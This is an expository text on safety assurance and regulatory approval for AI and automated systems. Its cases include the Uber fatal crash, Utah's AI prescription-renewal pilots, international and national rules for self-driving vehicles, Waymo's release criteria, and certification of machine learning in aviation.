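The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such crashes, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

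The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second before acting, which gave the driver time to respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was in control. The driver was watching a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of its drivers and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier, and its managers rarely watched the camera recordings of the driver.

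Supervisors tend to become more complacent as a system improves. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in 1,000 and its supervisor catches 90% of these mistakes, so that one trip in 10,000 goes wrong. If the system improves to make a tenth as many mistakes, but the bored supervisor now catches only half of them, one trip in 20,000 goes wrong, which is only half the original rate.

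A release plan should include tests of the people who supervise the AI system. Airport security services insert images of weapons into the X-rays that their staff screen, and record how many the staff find. A hospital could do the same with scans that contain a known bleed, and a car company can monitor where its drivers are looking. If supervisors miss too many planted errors, the supervised stage is less safe than the plan assumed.

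### Unsupervised use and sampled review

Limited unsupervised use is the first real test of the system on its own. Developers can limit it by capping the number of cases or by starting with reversible decisions. The cap should depend on the evidence so far. By the rule of three, a system that has handled *n* cases without a serious error could still make up to about 3*m*/*n* serious errors, on average, in the next *m* cases. Making a stage no larger than the one before it keeps that figure at or below three.

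People can still review every case afterwards, but the longer they wait, the less harm they can prevent. A doctor who finds a wrong prescription the next morning can phone the patient, but a month later the patient may already have been injured.

With sampled review, people check only a fraction of cases. This can reveal a common fault or a gradual decline, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. If a system makes ten harmful mistakes in a month, reviewers who check a random 5% of cases have a 60% chance of seeing none of them. At 10%, the chance is still 35%. Reviewers can do better by checking every case of the riskiest kinds and a random sample of the rest. They should not choose the sample based on the system's own confidence, because they would then miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

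### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah used several of these stages when it became the first American state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The agreement is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. The state's licensing division also signed, and promised not to enforce certain rules against unlicensed practice while Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant, kept to the terms. The service opened in January 2026.

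A patient proves their identity and sends a photograph of the prescription label or the pill bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug such as an opioid.

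| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Some published accounts of these phases differ from the signed agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the company checks 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires review of every case in that phase and doesn't introduce sampling until phase three. Some early news reports applied the threshold of 250 to each class of drug, but the agreement counts the first 250 patients overall.

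The state later changed this rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the Office's approval. This is a clear improvement because the list had about 190 drugs, and under the original rule the system could have started renewing blood thinners unsupervised after 250 patients, even if hardly any of them took one.

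The original gates had other weaknesses. The agreement lists measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system and how often pharmacists refer a case to a doctor, but sets no passing threshold for any of them. The Office or the company can end the pilot at any time, but no rule requires it to return to an earlier phase after a serious error.

The plan also has no silent stage. Doctronic's main evidence before launch was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases. Planning urgent-care treatment is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

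Utah set stricter conditions for advancing a later pilot between stages, as Bruce (2026) reported in October in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The pilot allows the company Nolla Health to use AI to prescribe acne creams to adults. At first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. That requirement ends only after physicians have agreed with the system at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has never missed a hard stop, a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the request or refer it to a person. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full review.

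### The first five months

In May 2026 Utah published a data sheet on Doctronic's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main figures. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise asked for more information, such as a laboratory result. Physicians considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest too cautious.

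A second physician then looked at the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. For every 100 requests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| System recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| System recommended renewal, and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| System recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 2 |
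| System referred the case, and the physician considered this right | 19 |
| System referred the case, and the physician considered this too cautious | 9 |

Second opinions could only raise the 97% figure, because they could turn a disagreement into an approval but nobody sought them on renewals that the first physician had approved. Doctronic would fail the 95% standard for Nolla with the first figure and pass with the second. Anyone setting a gate therefore has to define agreement as well as choose a threshold for it.

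Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the system's recommendations, although the state has since begun an independent evaluation. The physicians also worked from information the system had collected, so if it failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might have no reason to object. A fairer test would have some physicians interview the patient and decide before seeing the recommendation, much as the pathologists in the Paige study recorded a diagnosis before they saw the program's result.

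The coverage gives percentages without the number of cases they are based on, and Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small. If physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, for example, an agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 84% to 95%.

About three months after the Doctronic pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's progress page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic analyzed the disagreements and judged that they carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The Office did not yet have good evidence of benefits either.

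Even after 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate could be about 1.2%. At that rate, 1,000 renewals in phase two would include about 12 serious errors, all of which would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them. The count also has to include bad recommendations that a physician stopped in phase one, because patients may have avoided injury thanks to that review, and in phase two physicians no longer review renewals before they are issued.

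Doctronic and the state seem to differ on what should happen next. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. In its data sheet, the state welcomed the system's caution and said "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. If Doctronic tunes the system, the earlier cases will be weaker evidence for the new version, especially for patients whom the old one would have referred to a doctor.

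### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, even though the agreement provides for sharing performance results with the state medical board. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or may have started a medicine that interacts with the one being renewed.

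The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. It also invited the Board to examine the data and future proposals.

This answer was reasonable for phase one, where stopping would have ended the collection of evidence that posed fairly little risk to patients. It did not address the Board's objection to the later phases, in which the system will renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar complaint, writing that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

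The state defends the pilot more fully in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It argues that doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, that Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a doctor's approval, and that patients who run out of medicine come to harm. The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, but the state also concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient collected but may not show that a hospital stopped one last week.

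The memorandum also describes the drug list as excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it proposes laboratory tests for four medicines on the list. Three of the four prevent blood clots, and for these the Office wanted questions about bleeding before every renewal and a physician's visit at about 90 days. The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and has since removed it. It wanted Doctronic to delete a clause in its terms of service that denied liability for malpractice.

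A safety case should address hazards like these before the first patient uses the system, but it took public criticism from doctors and pharmacists to raise them. The state could correct the plan in phase one, while a physician was still checking each renewal.

In July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began. The twelve-month agreement ended in October 2026, and any continuation required a new decision from the Office.

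## Getting approval for self-driving vehicles

A company that has tested a self-driving vehicle and planned its release also needs approval, and who must give it depends on where the vehicle will drive.

| Place | Who must agree before the public can ride | What the company files |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal level | Nobody, if the vehicle meets the existing safety standards | Its own certification that the vehicle complies, and crash reports later |
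| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Test mileage, a safety case and emergency plans |
| European Union | A national approval authority, and the country where the vehicle will drive | Technical documents, test evidence and proof of a safety management system |
| Britain | The transport secretary, once the 2024 Act fully applies | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |

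### One set of requirements, two treaties

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global requirements for automated driving systems. It held two votes because its members belong to two overlapping treaties. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote and approved the rules unanimously. In the second vote, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the same rules to a 1998 agreement.

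UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) belongs to the 1958 agreement, whose members include Japan, South Korea and the EU countries. When an authority in one country approves a type of vehicle under R185, the other countries that apply the regulation accept the approval. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) belongs to the 1998 agreement and works as a template. Each country decides whether and how to write it into national law, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog. No company can get a vehicle approved under GTR 26 itself.

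R185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's 62 members on 30 July 2026, which gave them six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date of about a month after the vote, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The June vote was enough to establish GTR 26. Its signatories should now start their national procedures, and a country that decides it cannot adopt the rules has to explain why in writing, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator.

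According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, R185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It applies to systems that do all the driving within their ODD, including those that ask a person to take over at the ODD's limits. Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, comes under other rules.

Mutual recognition saves a manufacturer from arguing the same safety case in dozens of countries, but it also lets one authority's mistake put a dangerous vehicle on the roads in all of them. Companies can choose where to apply, and they may prefer an authority that asks fewer questions. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), Swiss delegates asked in January whether the draft's paragraph on authorities' competencies applied to countries that receive approved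 vehicles. Britain's delegate answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval.

### What the UN rules ask for

According to the same session reports, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's management system, its safety case and monitoring after release than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in Hamburg at up to 50 kilometres an hour, except in snow. It has to describe this operational design domain (ODD) in detail, including road types, weather, light and other traffic. It also has to show that it has a safety management system covering development, production, operation and everything after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the system needs regular independent audits from inside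 and outside the company. An auditor might ask who has the power to stop a release, or how the safety team would learn that a supplier had changed a sensor.

The company then needs evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It must show that its simulator is credible and explain the simulator's limits. An authority can ask for more tests or run its own. If the company reports that its simulated taxis always stop for a cyclist who swerves around a parked van, the authority could stage that event on a track with a dummy.

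The safety case must combine this evidence into an argument that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The rules set no crash rate for either claim, and their driving requirements are also qualitative. For example, the system must detect and respond to relevant objects, and its driving "shall not cause a collision". An independent party must review the safety case before the authority assesses it.

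After approval, the company must notify the authority promptly of critical events, follow up with a report soon afterwards, and report periodically on wider trends. Each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety data. The company must also use what it learns to update its hazard analysis. For example, a near miss with a tram should lead the company to revise a safety case that had ignored trams.

Authorities will have to apply R185 before they have final guidance on it. Delegates worked through nearly 60 requested changes to the guidance document in July, and the plan was to adopt it in March 2027, about two months after the regulation takes effect. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a British paper that found some requirements had no instructions for assessing them, while other instructions didn't correspond to any requirement. The first applicants may therefore get different answers from different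 authorities.

End-to-end systems pose a harder problem. In these systems, one neural network does the whole driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing what to do. Japan has told the drafting group that this makes it difficult to see why a car acted as it did, reproduce the behaviour or find the cause of a crash. A safety case for a conventional system can argue separately about detecting a cyclist, predicting a swerve and braking. With an end-to-end system, the company may be able to test only whether the car brakes. The group responsible for the next version of the rules has until January 2029 to deliver its draft amendments.

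### Objections from carmakers and consumers

When NHTSA asked for comments on the draft, a carmakers' association and a consumer group both criticised the human benchmark. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members make most of the vehicles sold in the United States, supported adopting the rules but wrote that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful" driver. Consumer Reports (2026) called the comparison a sound general idea that needs objective criteria.

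The draft guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers should explain how they define it and apply it in each country. This is workable, but it lets each company propose its own benchmark. One company might model a driver who reacts to a hazard in 0.75 seconds, and another a driver who takes 1.5 seconds. At 50 kilometres an hour, the slower driver travels about 10 metres further before braking, so the second company's system could pass with a stopping distance that would fail the first company's benchmark.

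The Alliance also objected to the rule against causing collisions, because sensors can be blocked, other road users are unpredictable and a car needs distance to stop. It preferred to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. The objection is partly fair. The rule does not ban every collision, but someone still has to decide who caused a crash, and American safety standards need requirements that a test can check objectively. The Alliance added that the rules do not specify how many scenarios are enough, so manufacturers cannot tell when to stop testing.

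The two groups disagree most about who should check the safety case. Consumer Reports warned that without independent assessment, the safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its system is safe enough. It wanted NHTSA to evaluate safety cases itself or require outside experts to do so. The Alliance opposed review before release. It argued that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth this would require, that the draft sets no deadline for decisions and provides no way to appeal them, and that delay would keep safer vehicles off the road. It would instead let NHTSA audit the documents and concentrate on vehicles already in use.

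A shortage of expert reviewers justifies training more of them and setting deadlines, but it does little to justify giving the final word to the company with the most to gain. An audit after release would also come too late for people injured by a flaw that a reviewer could have found in the documents. The Alliance has a stronger point when it asks what "independent" means. The draft did not say whether the reviewer could work in a separate department of the manufacturer, what qualifications the reviewer needed, or who would be liable if an approved system proved unsafe.

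American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents, so an engineer who writes down a doubt about the system may be creating evidence for a future claimant. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Without some protection, companies may write safety cases that leave out the doubts a reviewer most needs to see, but too much protection would prevent injured people from finding out what the company knew.

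The Alliance also complained that the reporting thresholds would cover any crash after which someone buys a bandage at a pharmacy or a vehicle needs towing. Crash data give some support to the complaint about towing, since operators of driverless fleets send a truck for cars with only slight damage. Consumer Reports wanted more detail in the reports, including whether the vehicle had left its ODD, whether remote staff were involved and how far the fleet had driven. The mileage matters most, because 40 crashes would be a poor record over 1 million miles and a good one over 100 million.

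### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles already decides who may test and deploy automated vehicles, so review before release is not in dispute there. The department approved a full revision of its rules on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the main points. Some provisions took effect at once, and others follow in stages.

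A company still needs to get the three permits in order, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deploying to the public. In each of the two testing phases, it has to complete 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 miles for heavy ones. A truck developer therefore needs a million test miles before it can apply to deploy. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would take 200 days to cover that distance.

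The higher figure makes sense because a heavy truck can do much more damage, but even 500,000 miles is far too few to learn much about the risk of deaths, so the safety case has to provide most of the assurance.

That safety case must cover 14 areas across the vehicle's hardware, its software and the company's operations. Operations matter because a robotaxi can be dangerous without hitting anyone, for example by blocking a fire engine. Under the new rules, a company must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can send an electronic order to keep vehicles out of an emergency zone, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes. Remote staff who drive or assist the vehicles need set qualifications and training.

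A permit covers only a stated vehicle and ODD, so a company that wants to add freeways, snow or a different kind of vehicle has to return to the department for approval. Waymo needed that approval in late 2025 to extend its permitted area across much more of the state. A company that wants to carry paying passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing and limousine services.

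The most contested change lifted California's ban on automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more. The Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, had opposed driverless trucks over both safety and jobs. When the department announced the rules, its director, Steve Gordon, said they support the industry's growth while improving safety and accountability. The department can test the safety argument as companies file their data, but it has no comparable way to answer the argument about jobs, because a safety case covers harm to road users, not drivers' lost income.

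The revised rules also make it easier to respond to problems. Police can issue a notice to the company when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law, and companies must report hard braking, system failures, stranded vehicles and miles travelled. The department can limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. These limits give it an alternative to suspending a company's permit, which it did to the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023.

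### Type approval in the European Union

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before a manufacturer can sell it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applied this system to fully automated vehicles, years before the UN rules. A manufacturer submits technical documents and test evidence to a national authority, which assesses the driving system and the manufacturer's safety management. The regulation lets each country decide where and how the vehicles may operate, so approval of a robotaxi does not give its owner the right to start a service in Paris.

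The scheme's main limit has been that manufacturers could use it only for small series, with no more than 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit in March 2026 for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed, and added technical requirements and test scenarios specific to parking. The limit still applied to robotaxis and driverless shuttles.

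This is a form of staged deployment across a whole industry. The Commission started with the use in which a mistake is most likely to cause only minor damage, and it can extend the change as evidence accumulates. But the cap is 1,500 registrations for each type of vehicle regardless of performance, so a company with an excellent record gets the same number as one with no record.

Inside Global Tech predicts that the EU will bring R185 into its approval system soon after it is adopted. Manufacturers could then sell automated vehicles in several large markets with one approval, but they would still need local permission to run services.

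### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's main law on self-driving vehicles, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, is not yet fully in force. It allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. The government is writing the detailed rules, including the safety principles it consulted on in 2026, and plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

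The Act makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for keeping each authorised vehicle up to the required standard. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives while the system is in control, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a vehicle does not need anyone on board who can drive, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys. Companies commit a criminal offence if they give the authorities false safety information or withhold information that matters to safety.

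That last rule addresses a weakness of every safety case, which is that the reviewer depends on what the company chooses to disclose. It also gives engineers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing, while the Alliance describes the opposite pressure in American courts.

A separate permit scheme covers passenger services, and the government planned to use it for pilots from spring 2026. A taxi-like service needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority as well as the national permit, so the local authority can refuse a service even if the vehicle is safe.

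### The United States federal position

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA investigates and orders recalls if something goes wrong. The standards cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but not how well a computer drives, so a company can add an automated driving system to an ordinary car without any federal approval for it. The company must report certain crashes under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021.

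A vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to get approved, because some standards assume that a human driver will use them. Its maker may need an exemption, which normally covers no more than 2,500 vehicles a year. A company therefore faces more federal scrutiny for removing the steering wheel than for replacing the driver. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) says that manufacturers have long seen the exemption process as a roadblock.

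The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace separate state rules with a federal framework. Covington described several such proposals in June, some of which would reform exemptions. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. Consumer Reports wants any federal law to leave states and cities in control of their own streets. If a federal law overrode California's permits without adding its own review, there would be nobody to approve a robotaxi before release.

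The United States voted for GTR 26, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly will not write it into federal law. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA instead asked for comments on new voluntary guidance, whose 15 possible chapters include a safety case and a safety management system. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. Companies could ignore the final guidance, though a lawyer might later question that decision in front of a jury.

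### What the three main standards contribute

Laws say little about how to do the engineering, so companies turn to industry standards. The three best known address different causes of harm.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a brake controller that stops working. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. The ratings combine into a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous work. A fault that could kill someone and would matter on most journeys is level B if almost any driver could cope with it. With no driver to cope with it, the same fault rises to level D unless the car itself has another way to stay in control. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that the standard encourages explicit safety cases and a clear link from each requirement to its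 tests.

ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. A camera may work as its maker intended and still fail to pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky. The standard sorts situations by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. Engineers try to make the known dangerous situations safe and to find the unknown ones through testing. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a passenger unbuckling to sleep across the back seat.

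UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the subjects that a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should address, from sensors and machine learning to maintenance and the behaviour of passengers, and requires an independent assessment. Koopman, who led the drafting, designed it so that a company has to respond to each item on a long list of known pitfalls or explain why that item does not apply. The standard also calls for measurements in service that would show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true.

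An engineer would use ISO 26262 to examine what happens if a self-driving vehicle's camera fails, and ISO 21448 to examine what happens if a working camera misses a lorry. A reviewer would use UL 4600 to check that the safety case covers both. None of the three standards sets an acceptable crash rate, so a company that follows them all still has to decide how safe its vehicles must be.

### How Waymo approves its own software

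Because no federal official approves a new version of Waymo's software, the company has to make that decision itself. Its twelve acceptance criteria deal with hazards in the vehicle's design, in its driving and in the running of the service. They include:

- system safety and cybersecurity, such as whether the car can stop safely after a part fails;
- performance in simulated conflicts, compared with an attentive human driver;
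- the predicted rate of collisions, with a separate look at those that could cause serious injury;
- behaviour around pedestrians and cyclists;
- compliance with traffic rules;
- impeded progress, meaning cars that get stuck or block the road;
- field safety, meaning problems that come to light in cars already in service.

Separate criteria reveal problems that a single score would hide. Suppose a new version of the software brakes whenever a pedestrian stands near the kerb. Its cars would be predicted to hit fewer pedestrians, but they might block junctions and get hit from behind more often. A company that looked only at pedestrian injuries would release this version, while one that also examined rear-end crashes and traffic obstruction would probably send it back to the engineers.

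At Waymo, specialists assess each version and present the results to senior managers, who make the final decision. These managers can delay a release, but they work for a company that gains from launching it. Waymo publishes its criteria without most of the thresholds a version must meet. An outsider can see that the company predicts the number of serious collisions before it releases a version, but not how many it would accept.

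An outside audit can reduce that problem, but only within its scope. In 2025 Waymo had TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audit its safety case programme. Such an audit examines how a company builds, reviews and updates its safety case. It can reveal missing evidence, unclear responsibilities or unanswered objections. It does not measure the crash rate, repeat the simulations or approve each later version of the software. An authority applying R185 could go further, because it can demand more tests and refuse approval.

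## Getting machine learning certified in aircraft and trains

Waymo's managers can decide for themselves to release new driving software, but an aircraft maker needs an aviation authority to approve the design, including the software, before the aircraft carries passengers. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and mainly the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU. Both agencies decide how much scrutiny a piece of software needs based on what could happen if it failed.

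### How severity determines the work

Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and rate the worst effect of each failure. The rating limits how often the failure may happen and gives the software a design assurance level from A to E. Developers must then meet a set number of objectives in DO-178C, the software standard that both agencies accept. The limits below are EASA's for large aeroplanes.

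| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Limit per flight hour | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in 1 billion | 71 |
| Hazardous, such as a few deaths or a badly overloaded crew | B | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| Major, such as injuries or much more work for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| Minor, such as a change to the flight plan | D | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
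| No effect on safety | E | None | 0 |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough arithmetic that regulators did decades ago. Airliners then had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these accidents were caused by failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed one accident from system failures per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours. The limit applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure at the limit would happen about once in 333 years.

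Engineers calculate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours from the failure rates of parts, because the rule of three would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure to confirm it directly. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

The calculation does not work for software, because two computers running the same program will produce the same error at the same moment. Aviation authorities therefore do not assign software a failure rate and instead require stricter development at the higher levels. Level A means that a program has passed the strictest checks, whether or not anyone has measured how often it fails.

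### Why a trained network does not fit DO-178C

Under DO-178C, developers trace every requirement down to code and every piece of code back to a requirement, because code without a requirement might do something nobody asked for. They also measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the code. At Level A, the tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. For a program that sounds a warning if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, that takes three tests: gear up at 300 feet, gear down at 300 feet, and gear up at 2,000 feet.

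Developers cannot do this tracing for a network that has learned to recognise runways. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, gives the example of a large network whose thousands of weights perform basic arithmetic and cannot be traced to a higher-level requirement. Test coverage also becomes meaningless. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Developers could reach full coverage with one photograph of a runway, even if the network later mistook a motorway for a runway.

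The program that multiplies inputs by weights is still ordinary code, and the FAA expects developers to check it in the traditional way. Developers lack a method for showing that the weights produce the right behaviour.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels according to what is left for people to do, as described in its paper for a conference of aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The examples here are illustrative.

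| AI level | Role of the system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions | Sorting old maintenance records |
| 1 | Assists a person | Suggesting airports for a diversion |
| 2 | Acts under a person's oversight | Changing the route while the pilot can override it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Flying a cargo drone that nobody is watching |

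These levels are separate from the design assurance levels. A Level 1 assistant that suggests the wrong landing speed could still contribute to a serious accident.

EASA asks for "learning assurance" instead of code tracing. Much of the work matches York's AMLAS stages for data, training, verification and deployment, but developers also have to state how much worse the model could perform on new data than it did in tests. This is probably the hardest demand, because the provable limits for large networks are often too loose to be useful.

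According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained on labelled examples before installation, and none in aircraft parts at Level A or B.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They respond to the AI Act, which leaves aircraft to aviation law. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had still not published its responses in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's technical guidance is further ahead. EASA (2026) released a draft in June 2026 that covers Level 3 and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August.

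### The FAA's roadmap and the joint standard

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Developers can have each version of a fixed model assessed once. The FAA treats models that keep learning in flight as a research topic. It wants companies to start with low-risk uses.

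Collins Aerospace did so with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower conventional calculation, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. A wrong suggestion might waste fuel, so the function is at Level D. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that such a network meets the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing procedures can handle machine learning. One of the three works for Collins. The example also provides little evidence about Levels A to C, where a pilot may have no time to reject bad advice.

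The roadmap scheduled position papers on particular uses for early 2026 but gave no date for general guidance. It suggested that agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project, still recommends new standards and certification processes.

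Both agencies are helping to write a joint standard, which the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European partner EUROCAE calls ED-324. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for Levels A and B.

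EASA worries about whether the standard will be ready in time to support its rules. The FAA thinks the standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to measure, among other things, the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside its intended conditions. The FAA's objection is strong. A careful process was good evidence for ordinary code partly because engineers could also read the code. They cannot read a neural network in this way, so certification has to rely more on measurements of the finished model.

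A company whose product satisfies either the FAA or EASA may still have to repeat the work for the other agency. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies agreed in June 2026 to regularly review their approval routes and flight-deck automation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these schemes depend on rating the severity of a failure correctly. A wrong rating contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people in total. The software involved, MCAS, used no machine learning and did what its specification required.

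Boeing added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail, and it relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

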